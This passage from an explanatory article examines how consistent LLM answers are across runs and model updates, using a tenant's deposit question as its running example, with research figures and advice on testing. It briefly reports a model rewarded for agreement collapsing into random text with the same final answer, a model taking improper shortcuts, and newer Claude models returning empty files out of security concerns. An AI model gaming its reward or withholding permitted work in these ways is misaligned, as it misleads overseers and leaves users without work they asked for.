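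Related questions can also expose an error that the model repeats every time. Suppose a model always answers that Anna was born before Ben, Ben before Clara, and Clara before Anna. Each answer is stable, but at least one must be wrong. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, use "self-consistent" in this other sense, meaning free of contradictions. When GPT-4o compared dates within three sets of 20 items, 1% to 14% of its comparisons conflicted with the overall order. Lin and colleagues add that a set of answers can contain no contradictions and still be false.

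### What disagreement shows

When a question has only one right answer, a split between runs shows the minimum number that are wrong. If ten runs split seven to three, at least three are wrong, and if the most common answer appears only four times, at least six are. If all ten runs agree, they could all be right or all be wrong.

Disagreement also changes the odds more than agreement does. In the example with three groups of questions, a single answer is right 74% of the time. Five matching answers raise this to 85%, but if the five don't all match, the chance that any one of them is right drops to little more than half. The tenant needs only a few runs to look for a split, and if they all agree, checking a government page is a better use of time than a sixth run.

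Answers can differ without conflicting. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave October 1, 1998 and others only 1998. Their method counted these as different meanings and flagged a probable error, although both were correct. Longer texts also differ in what they cover. One biography may begin with family and another with work, so the researchers broke GPT-4's biographies into single claims and tested each with its own questions.

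Many requests have more than one good answer. If the tenant asks for a letter to the landlord, ten runs may produce ten different letters, all of them usable. Some legal questions are also open to argument, such as those in the appeals cases that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme studied.

A question can also leave out a fact that the answer depends on. If the tenant doesn't mention where the apartment is, one run may answer under one state's law and another run under a different state's, and both answers may be right about the law they applied. The same can happen if the question doesn't say whether the paint had faded or a child had drawn on it. The tenant should add the missing facts and ask again before taking a split as a sign of error.

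## How training can make answers more repeatable without making them right

Training also affects how strongly five matching answers indicate a correct one. Ding ran fixed snapshots of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini 20 times each on 48 GPQA questions. The majority answer was right on 48% of the questions for both models. But GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its runs on 81% of the questions, compared with 63% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini. Ding suspects that post-training concentrated GPT-4.1's probability on single answers, but did not test this.

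### How rewards narrow the range of answers

A base model is trained to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of answers that earn a high reward. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, other answers become less likely, and separate runs agree more often.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this narrowing as a feedback loop. A model with a narrower range of answers tries fewer alternatives during training. It therefore finds fewer new answers that earn a reward, and training reinforces an even smaller set.

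Suppose a model answers the deposit question with "no" in 60% of runs and "yes" in 40%, and training narrows this to 95% and 5%:

| | 60/40 | 95/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs agree | 52% | 90.5% |
| Five runs agree | 9% | 77% |
| A single run is right, if "no" is correct | 60% | 95% |
| A single run is right, if "yes" is correct | 40% | 5% |
| At least one of five runs is right, if "yes" is correct | 92% | 23% |

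If "no" is correct, the tenant gets a better answer on most attempts. If "yes" is correct, the model is now wrong 19 times out of 20, and five runs usually won't show the disagreement that would have warned the tenant.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how far the distribution can move when the reward goes to whichever answer is most common:

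p_new = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here p is the probability of the most common answer, and β sets the penalty for departing from the starting model. Each full update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct. With a β of about 0.39, the odds grow by a factor of about 12.7, which raises the probability from 60% to 95%. A second update of the same size would raise it to 99.6%. Each step of real training makes only part of a full update, but He and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 100% as long as the same answer remains the most common.

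Training with an answer key, by contrast, rewards "yes" if it is correct, even though only 40% of runs produce it, so "yes" can overtake "no". The distribution still narrows, but toward the right answer.

### Agreement as the reward

Some researchers deliberately reward agreement, because it lets them train on questions whose answers nobody has supplied. In Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *TTRL*, a model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer serves as the label. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. The researchers trained models on the questions of each test separately, without the answer key. The table shows the percentage of single runs that were right for one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

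| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6 | 68.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 29.1 | 27.7 |

Narrowing alone can't explain the gains in mathematics. At best, it would make every run give the original model's most common answer, but single runs of the trained model were right more often than answers chosen by vote across 64 runs of the original. Training must also have changed which answer was most common on some questions.

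The rewards were also more accurate than the votes. On AIME, the most common answer was right for 37% of the problems at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose two runs out of ten give the same wrong number and the other eight give eight different wrong numbers. The vote picks a wrong answer, which training then reinforces, but the other eight runs correctly earn nothing, so eight of the ten rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Lucky hits should happen less often when a question has only four options, which may be one reason the method did little for GPQA.

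In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave the same model a similar reward but trained it for longer. When the model trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 mathematics problems, its accuracy on separate tests at first rose as fast as it did with an answer key. Accuracy roughly doubled by its peak, after 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed while the agreement reward jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This behavior earns the maximum reward because the model's answers to each problem all agree.

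He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Even with the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training on 512 or more problems caused a collapse within 600 steps, but training on 128 or fewer did not.

They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confidence. For 22 of the problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. For the other three, it changed whether the model's answer at temperature 0 was correct.

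In another experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps of training on agreement, the majority answers to all 32 were wrong, but accuracy on two mathematics competitions had improved. A model's average score can therefore rise while its errors on particular questions become entrenched.

In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems, half of which had a wrong majority answer at the start. After 200 steps, at least 95% of samples gave the same answer on between 66% and 79% of the problems that had not already been close to unanimous. The accuracy of single runs rose from 35% to 48%. But when a separate model picked the best of 32 solutions to each problem, its picks were right 60% of the time with solutions from the untrained model and 53% with solutions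 from the trained one. Training had removed some right answers that the separate model could otherwise have picked.

Adding a bonus for rare answers prevented this collapse, but single runs were then right only 37% of the time. Hwang and Hwang also prove, for a simplified model of training on one question, that a bonus which treats all answers alike cannot change how they rank by frequency. It can keep a right answer among the samples, but it cannot make that answer more common than a wrong one that ranks above it.

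An outside check can help keep training from reinforcing wrong answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer's share of the vote grows during training, and corrects this by checking answers with an external tool before rewarding them. Shafayat and colleagues found that holding back 1% of the DAPO problems, with their answers, was enough to show when to stop training.

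### Which stage of training removes the variety

These experiments are extreme cases, and reinforcement learning is not always the main cause of narrowing in ordinary post-training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The changes in the table are percentages of the base model's variety:

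| Line of models | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. The Think line's examples came from only two other models, which probably explains its sharp loss of variety. Preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers, removed more variety from the Instruct line because that line had more left. The effect of reinforcement learning varied by task. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it reduced the Instruct line's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

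Some of the variety lost in training consisted of mistakes. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, but about 60% remained on the mathematics tests, so training had also made the correct mathematics solutions more alike.

The final Think model answered 93% of the GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model. Voting over 16 runs added only 0.4% to its accuracy, compared with 24% for the base model. But on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the misconception was often the most common answer.

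### Agreement before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if the agreement between its runs matches its accuracy, so when 70% of runs give the same answer, that answer is right 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* with more than 650 experiments and 50 answers per question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with fewer than a billion parameters.

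The researchers attribute this to how base models learn. Training to predict text penalizes a model for giving too much probability to the wrong continuation. If a model puts 70% on answers that are right only 60% of the time, it can reduce the penalty by lowering its confidence. Rewarding good answers doesn't encourage the same correction, because a model gets the most reward by always giving the answer most likely to be rewarded.

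Many of the post-trained models were overconfident, meaning that their runs agreed with each other more often than their answers were correct. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that also had preference training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

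Agreement can also understate accuracy. When base models reasoned step by step on GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, even though it often had only a small lead. The post-trained models were also underconfident on GSM8K when they reasoned, but overconfident on harder math.

An invented example shows how accuracy can rise while unanimous answers become less reliable. Suppose a calibrated model answers yes-or-no questions. On half of them, 95% of its runs favor one answer, which is right 95% of the time. On the other half, 60% of its runs favor one answer, which is right 60% of the time. Training then narrows the second half from 60/40 to 95/5 without changing which answer leads:

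| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A single run is right | 71% | 75% |
| Five runs agree | 43% of questions | 77% of questions |
| The answer is right when five runs agree | 91% | 78% |

Before training, five matching answers nearly always come from the first half of the questions. After training, they come equally often from both halves, so the tenant can't tell which half the deposit question belongs to. The steadier choices of newer OpenAI models in the gambling test could partly reflect this kind of narrowing, as well as better arithmetic.

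Companies rarely offer the base versions of their commercial models, so outsiders can't repeat these comparisons on them. Ding's small test of three Claude models found a similar mismatch between agreement and accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, with 94% of its runs giving its majority answer on average. But that answer was right on 58% of the questions, compared with 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models differ in many ways besides post-training, so the test doesn't establish that post-training caused the mismatch.

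### Training for the same answer to every wording

Some inconsistency is a fault, such as answering no to one wording of the deposit question and yes to another. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trains models to answer consistently when a question is reworded. It notes that better prompts can reduce the problem but add work to every request and leave the model itself inconsistent.

*RoParQ* (2025) trained models on several wordings of each question. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this raised a consistency score from 2.186 to 2.629. The score is based on how much accuracy varies between wordings. A model that got every wording wrong would also show little variation, so the score is informative only alongside accuracy.

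Training a model to agree across wordings carries the same risk as training it to agree across repeated runs. Suppose a model answers five wordings of a question and training makes all five answers match the majority. If three were right, training corrects the other two, but if three gave the same wrong answer, it makes the two right ones wrong as well. Training on answers known to be correct avoids this problem for the questions it covers.

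*Position* (2026) argues that developers should train models for several kinds of consistency, including a match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A model can check without help whether it gives the same answer to two wordings of a question. Developers need an outside source of right answers to train it to state its confidence accurately.

### Measuring agreement again for each version

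A new version can change what agreement means in either direction, so anyone who relies on it should test each version on questions with known answers. The questions should resemble the real ones and preferably be too new or too obscure for the model to have learned the answers in training. The test is simple:

1. Run each question as many times as in normal use, for example five.
2. Sort the questions by how many runs agreed.
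3. For each level of agreement, calculate how often the majority answer was right.
4. Repeat the test whenever the model, the reasoning setting or the prompt changes.

A company might find that answers that were the same in every run were right 91% of the time with the old model version and 78% with the new one. If it needs 90% accuracy, requiring more matching runs won't help, because extra runs don't correct errors that the model makes every time. The company would have to check more answers by other means or keep the old version.

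In Ding's study, a simulated system without such a test passed questions to a more expensive model when a cheaper one's runs disagreed. The system's accuracy never exceeded 36%, while GPT-4.1 mini alone reached 40%. The system passed the hard questions to GPT-4.1, whose answers were more consistent across runs but no more accurate.

The test needs a fair number of questions. If 80 out of 100 unanimous answers are right, the true rate could easily be eight points higher or lower. The tenant could try ten housing questions whose answers are on a government website. Three wrong answers among ten unanimous ones would be a clear warning, but the tenant could get ten right answers even if the error rate were about 25%.

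## Whether a changed answer after an update is a correction or a regression

The tenant got a no about the deposit before the update and a yes after it. Suppose five runs on each date were unanimous, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Unless the law has changed, one of the two answers is wrong, but the runs can't show which. It helps to know how often updates correct wrong answers and how often they do the reverse, which researchers can measure using questions with known answers.

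### The outcomes of an update

Suppose a researcher puts the same 100 questions to an old and a new version of a model:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both versions right | 76 |
| Old right, new wrong (regression) | 4 |
| Old wrong, new right (correction) | 9 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 8 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 3 |

The old version answers 80 questions correctly (76 + 4) and the new one 85 (76 + 9). The answer changes on 16 questions (4 + 9 + 3). Of these, the new answer is right on 9 (56%), the old answer on 4 (25%), and neither on 3.

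When the two versions disagree, the new answer is therefore the better choice, because it is right more than twice as often as the old one. But it is less reliable than the new version's answers in general, since the new version is right on 85% of all the questions but on only 56% of those where it contradicts the old version.

The tenant's odds are slightly better than 56%, because two different answers to a yes-or-no question can't both be wrong. Without the last row of the table, the new answer is right in 9 of 13 cases, or 69%.

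Researchers disagree about whether that last row matters. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) calls changes from one wrong answer to another benign. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, count them as a drawback because people may have learned to work around a model's familiar mistakes. A user without an answer key also can't tell these changes from corrections. If the tenant asks how many days the landlord has to return the deposit and the answer changes from 14 to 30, the right number may still be 21.

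### When the new answer deserves preference

Questions that both versions get right add the same amount to both scores, so they cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other:

new accuracy − old accuracy = corrections − regressions

On a fixed set of questions, the change in accuracy equals the share of answers corrected minus the share that regressed. In the example, 85 − 80 = 9 − 4. Corrections outnumber regressions exactly when accuracy on those questions rises, and the two are equally common when it stays level. If accuracy falls, the old answer is more likely to be right than the new one when the two differ.

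In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of several models grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3. They counted a grade as right if it matched a human assessor's. Replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 turned 21.8% of the grades from wrong to right and 6.7% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose by 15.1 percentage points.

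If accuracy rises after an update, a changed answer is more likely to be a correction than a regression, but the size of the rise doesn't show how much more likely. On 100 questions, a gain of five points could come from 5 corrections and no regressions, or from 25 corrections and 20 regressions. In the second case, when exactly one of the two answers is right, it is the new one only 56% of the time.

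The rule also applies to each kind of question separately. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions were about housing law:

| | Housing law | Other subjects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Old version right | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| New version right | 14 | 71 | 85 |
| Corrections | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Regressions | 3 | 1 | 4 |

When the two versions disagree on housing law, the old one is right three times as often as the new one, even though the new one is five points more accurate overall. A tenant who had read only the overall figure would prefer the new version's answer.

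Real updates show the same pattern. Cacioli compared two pairs of small open models on questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Llama 3.1 was 1.6 points more accurate than Llama 3 overall, but in physics about two answers improved for every three that got worse. Qwen 3 gained 2.8 points over Qwen 2.5, but in law four answers improved for every five that got worse. The two families got worse in different subjects, so a user can't assume that any subject is always safe from regressions.

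Whether an update improves accuracy can depend as much on the prompt as on the subject. Yu and colleagues tested two prompts for grading passages. On one collection, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered accuracy from 56% to 36% when the models graded each passage directly, but raised it from 39% to 45% when they worked through a list of questions that a good passage should answer.

### How many changed answers to check

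Only changed answers can reveal which version is better, so a company doesn't need to check the rest. Cormier and colleagues describe running both versions on a very large set of unlabeled examples, collecting those on which they differ, and having people label only those. They also worked out how many of the changes must be improvements before chance becomes an unlikely explanation:

| Changed answers checked | Improvements needed |
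|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 527 |

By this standard, the 100-question example is weak evidence that the new version is better. It has 9 corrections and 4 regressions, and if the two versions were equally good, at least 9 of those 13 changes would be corrections about 13% of the time.

Unnecessary changes make an improvement harder to confirm. In the earlier example of a rise in accuracy from 90% to 91%, people need to check only 10 changed answers if 1% of answers change, but almost 1,000 if 19% change.

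### Allowing for ordinary variation

Some apparent corrections and regressions would occur even without an update. A version that is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question gives different answers in 42% of pairs of runs. Half of those pairs go from right to wrong and look like regressions, and the other half go from wrong to right and look like corrections. This noise adds equally to both counts, so it doesn't bias the difference between them, but it makes an update look more disruptive than it is.

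One can subtract the noise with Ning and Li's formula for excess change. If the old version is right with probability a and the new one with probability b, one answer from each will differ with probability

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b

Repeats differ with probability 2a(1 − a) for the old version and 2b(1 − b) for the new one. Subtracting the average of these two leaves

excess change = (b − a)²

If an update moves the chance of a right answer from 10% to 90%, the excess is 64 percentage points. If it moves the chance from 70% to 80%, old and new answers differ in 38% of pairs, repeats differ in 37% on average, and the excess is only 1 point. The formula therefore detects reversed answers well but barely registers modest shifts. Even in the second case, when the old and new answers differ, the new one is right 63% of the time (0.24 / 0.38).

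To tell whether a particular answer really changed, it is necessary to ask both versions several times. Cacioli compared single answers at temperature 0 with ten sampled runs per version for the two Llama models. Comparing single answers marked 329 questions as changed, but the ten runs showed no reliable change for 83 of these (25%). It also missed 179 of the 425 questions (42%) that had reliably changed, because the chance of a right answer had changed while the answer at temperature 0 had not.

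These percentages are approximate, since Cacioli applied one noise threshold to every question. A change counted as "reliable" if the number of right answers in ten runs shifted by at least two. But if an unchanged version answers a question correctly 70% of the time, two sets of ten runs would differ by that much in 46% of cases, so some of the "reliable" changes were probably noise.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used a stricter standard. They ran every question 50 times on each version and counted it as reliably changed only if its share of right answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the shift passed a statistical test adjusted for the number of questions. When they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, so that no real difference remained, the procedure found no changes. But the standard left many cases unclear, up to 25% of the questions in one comparison.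 For example, a fall from 35 to 25 right answers out of 50 would not count, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

### Regressions before chatbots

Updates to much simpler systems cause regressions too. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained an image-labeling program twice, changing only the random starting weights. Both copies were 78.3% accurate, but they gave different labels to 10.4% of the images, so replacing one with the other would have produced many regressions.

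Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate as the share of all test items that go from right to wrong. Other researchers divide by the number the old version got right, so the 100-question example has a rate of 4% by the first definition and 5% by the second. To compare updates between models of different accuracy, Yan and colleagues also use a relative rate:

relative rate = regressions / (old accuracy × new error rate)

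The denominator is the regression rate expected if the new version's mistakes fell on questions at random. In the example, that is 0.80 × 0.15, or 12%, so the relative rate is 4 / 12, or 0.33. The new version therefore keeps the old one's right answers much better than an unrelated model with the same accuracy would.

Echterhoff and colleagues measured regressions in language models they had trained for particular tasks. When they replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%. Regressions occurred on 10.3% of the questions, so corrections must have occurred on about 10.4%. A user who saw an answer change after that update would have had almost no reason to prefer either answer. Between two versions of Microsoft's Phi, accuracy rose much more, from 32% to 70%, and regressions occurred on only 2.5% of the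 questions.

### Equal accuracy after compression

A provider can make a model cheaper to run by storing its weights with fewer bits. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared compressed models with the originals on seven tests. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 percentage points, but with some methods up to 13.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. One 8-bit method caused almost no switches.

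On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer that changes at random has only a one-in-three chance of becoming right. Accuracy can still hold steady because wrong answers change more often. Dutta and colleagues explain this difference by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices, since a small disturbance is more likely to overturn a narrow lead. In the largest Llama 2 model, the average margin on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. Compressing the model to 4 bits changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

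If such a model starts with 60 right answers out of 100, compression makes about 3 of them wrong and changes about 5.3 of the 40 wrong ones. If a third of those 5.3 become right, the model loses 3 right answers and gains 1.8, so its accuracy falls by only about 1 point. In practice, more than a third become right, because the remaining options are not equally likely.

Unlike an upgrade, compression is not meant to make the model better. If the provider has only compressed the model, there is no reason to prefer the new answer, and it may be slightly worse. The tenant would see the same model name and a changed answer whether the model was upgraded or compressed.

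### Regressions in current models

Xu and Wu tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July and August 2026. They used 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 tests of following exact instructions. Every model ran at medium reasoning effort. The table shows the two successive updates:

| Update | Questions | Change in accuracy (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
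|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every row contains both improvements and regressions, with more improvements where accuracy rose and more regressions where it fell. A person who preferred the newer model's answer to an olympiad problem would have done well after the first update and badly after the second.

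These rates are probably higher than most users would encounter. Xu and Wu chose tests with many questions that the models answered correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others, since questions that every version always gets right can't reveal a change. They rejected several common tests, including GPQA Diamond, because they had too few such questions.

Yu and colleagues found a much wider range with direct grading of search results. Regressions affected 2.3% of grades when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 28.0% when GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini. The 28.0% must be a share of all grades, although the paper describes it as more than a quarter of the old version's correct grades. Accuracy fell by over 20 points, more than losing 28.0% of the correct grades could explain. GPT-5 mini therefore got wrong nearly half of the grades that GPT-4o mini had got right.

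Some of the 2.3% for Gemini may be noise. The researchers ran the Gemini models three times and found that average accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points, but random changes to individual grades could have canceled out.

Newer versions of the strongest models can also do worse than earlier ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) tested successive models on difficult science questions and checked whether they reached their answers by legitimate methods. Accuracy rose with each version of GPT and Gemini Pro, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.7 and took improper shortcuts more often. A right answer reached by a shortcut counts as a correction in the table of outcomes, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do on a similar question where the shortcut fails.

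Answers can regress even if the model doesn't change. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures regressions on individual queries after a system gets a new search component.

### Changes that are neither

Sometimes both answers were right when given, because the law changed between the tenant's questions. In other cases, the new version may have learned of a change that the old one had missed. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's return policy that changes often. A test with an outdated answer key would count an up-to-date answer as a regression, so test maintainers have to update the key as well.

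Answers can also change because of a new policy on what the model should answer. GPT-4 answered most opinion poll questions in March 2023 and declined most of them in June, but that does not show whether its earlier answers were accurate. *Test Before You Deploy* reports a small trial in which an older Claude model filled in a data file even though information was missing, while three newer ones returned an empty file because of security concerns. The change is a loss for a company that needs the file, but it is not evidence that the older output was wrong.

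A change in formatting can make a model's answers look worse in substance than they are. Xu and Wu used instruction tests with a strict and a loose scoring rule, which differ only in how much variation in format they allow. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score fell by 3.9 points under the strict rule and by 0.04 under the loose one. As with GPT-4's formatting changes in 2023, the regression mattered mainly to software that needs an exact format.

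The new version may also interpret the same question differently. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the reasoning behind thousands of right and wrong grades that successive Gemini models gave using the same criteria. With direct grading, it attributed 31% of the regressions to giving too much weight to one detail and 14% to applying the criteria too strictly. These percentages are rough because the researchers checked only 50 of the explanations by hand.

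*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) includes a question asking for the loudest animal on Earth. Qwen 2.5 answered "blue whale", which matched the answer key, and Qwen 3 answered "howler monkey". Howler monkeys are among the loudest land animals, so the newer model may have taken "on Earth" to mean "on land".

### Training new versions to keep old right answers

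Developers can reduce regressions during training. Cormier and colleagues trained the new version partly on the old one's predictions, giving more weight to those that were correct. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) showed that training a new model to imitate the old one is equivalent to explicitly limiting how many predictions may change.

Training a new model simply to imitate the old one also preserves the old one's mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore proposed focal distillation, which penalizes the new model for departing from the old one, with a larger penalty on examples the old one got right. In a test with two image models of the same design, this cut regressions from 6.4% to 2.4% of images, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging the outputs of many models cut regressions further, to 1.7%, but needed about 15 times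 as many parameters.

Echterhoff and colleagues adapted the idea to language models by training a small add-on to the new model. Where the add-on already predicts the right token, it learns to match the new model; otherwise, it learns to match the old one. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, regressions on HellaSwag fell from 10.3% to 6.1%.

Part of that gain came from higher accuracy rather than from keeping more of the old answers. The add-on raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%, and a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to regress. Yan and colleagues' relative rate fell from 0.52 to 0.41, about a fifth, while the number of regressions fell by 41%.

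These methods need the training process and the old model's outputs, so only a developer can use them. They are also less attractive when the old version was poor. Echterhoff and colleagues question whether a new model should imitate one that solved only 3% of a set of math problems.

### What a user can check without knowing the answer

In updates of small open models, Sheng and Lu found that a new model's low confidence in its answer was a much better sign of a regression when the old answer was known to be right. They measured how often a regression received a higher risk score than another question, with 50% being no better than guessing. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, scores based on low confidence did this 82% to 85% of the time when the researchers already knew that the old answer was right. Without that knowledge, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, probably because the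 old version had often been wrong on the same difficult questions.

Other signals, such as how far the new model's probabilities had moved from the old one's, worked better for some programming tasks and updates, but none worked for all of them. Most also require access that chatbot users don't have.

Using the old model for risky questions didn't help much either. Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to it in three test cases, which restored some right answers but undid some corrections. Only one case showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or about three questions, on a set of 164 programming problems.

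The tenant can do better by looking for the reason the answers differ:

1. Ask each version what facts it is assuming, such as the state, the date and the condition of the paint. If the old version is no longer available, compare the reasons in the saved answers. Then ask the new version again with those facts included.
2. If the answers still differ, find the specific rule on which they disagree. "Does the landlord have to pay for repainting when paint has faded?" is easier to look up than the whole dispute.
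3. Check that rule on a government page, including the date it took effect.
4. If the page doesn't settle it, look for test results on legal questions for the two versions. An overall score is a weaker guide.

A personal test of ten questions is too small to show which version is better at housing law, because at the change rate in the 100-question example, only one or two answers would change. The tenant would need about 60 questions to see ten changes, and nine of those would have to be improvements for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

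If none of this resolves the matter, the tenant should treat the answer as unknown. The 69% from the example holds only if accuracy rose on questions like this one. One mistake may also be much worse than the other. A tenant who wrongly accepts the yes could give up the whole deposit, while one who wrongly accepts the no might only send the landlord a needless letter.

### Tests before a company adopts an update

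A company that builds software on a pinned snapshot can test a new version before switching to it. *Test Before You Deploy* (April 2026) proposes release gates for these tests. The company writes down what its software needs from the model, groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and blocks the update if any group misses its threshold. For a programming assistant, the paper suggests that over 95% of database code should pass its tests, all structured data should follow the required format, and no code should fail a security check.

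Separate thresholds prevent gains in one group from hiding regressions in another. The paper reports a manual trial of this approach with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login code stayed stable across versions, but the structured data changed more. Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in unrequested information.

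Three to five runs are too few to test such thresholds. A model that passes a test 90% of the time would pass five runs in a row 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To show with reasonable confidence that the pass rate is at least 95%, a company would need 59 runs without a failure. To show that fewer than 1% of outputs fail a security check, it would need about 300 runs without a failure.

A very strict gate has the opposite problem, because even the old version might fail it. If an unchanged model passes each of 100 tests 99.5% of the time, it would fail at least one in 39% of attempts. The paper acknowledges that its thresholds rest on intuition. A company can calibrate them by running the old version through the gate several times and seeing how often it fails.

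Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on both a fixed set of tests, to check whether old abilities have survived, and a fresh set. The fresh set matters because, as Cormier and colleagues point out, trying many changes on the same questions eventually produces improvements by chance, and real use gradually becomes less like any fixed set.

Abbas and colleagues also count how often an update changes what the system does with a request, such as answering it, declining it or passing it to a person. They treat a change as a sign that someone should look at that request, not as a failure in itself. The count misses cases where the system answers both before and after the update but the answers differ, so it has to be used alongside a check of correctness.

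Counting regressions is not enough to decide whether to adopt an update, because some matter much more than others. For example, four payments to the wrong customer outweigh nine better-worded meeting notes. Abbas and colleagues therefore set fixed limits on the probability of severe failures, regardless of gains elsewhere.

If a new version fails the gate, the company can revise its prompts and test again. It can also keep the old version, but then it gives up the corrections. For Llama 3.1 in the search-grading study, this would have meant giving up corrections to 21.8% of the grades to avoid regressions in 6.7%. To keep more of the corrections, the company can use the old snapshot only for the groups of requests that failed, and the new one for everything else, until the provider retires the old snapshot.

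## What an answer that survives an update shows

If the chatbot still says no after the update, the tenant may feel that a second model has confirmed the first one's answer. In the 100-question example, the answer stayed the same on 84 questions. Both versions were right on 76 of these and gave the same wrong answer on 8, so an unchanged answer is right about 90% of the time, compared with 85% for all of the new version's answers and 80% for all of the old version's.

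The new version repeated 76 of the old version's 80 right answers (95%) and 8 of its 20 wrong ones (40%). When an answer survives the update, the odds that it was right therefore rise from 4:1 to 9.5:1, a factor of about 2.4 (95 / 40).

Both versions failed on 11 questions. The table changes only how many of those 11 got the same wrong answer from both:

| Same wrong answer | Unchanged answers | Right when unchanged |
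|---|---|---|
| 0 of 11 | 76 | 100% |
| 8 of 11 | 84 | 90% |
| 11 of 11 | 87 | 87% |

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two versions that both get it wrong always give the same answer. The tenant's figure is therefore 87%, only two points above the 85% for any answer from the new version.

How much an unchanged answer shows also depends on how many questions both versions get wrong. If the two versions' mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 3 questions in 100 (0.20 × 0.15) and both would be right on 68 (0.80 × 0.85). An unchanged answer would then be right at least 96% of the time (68 / 71).

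### Why versions share errors

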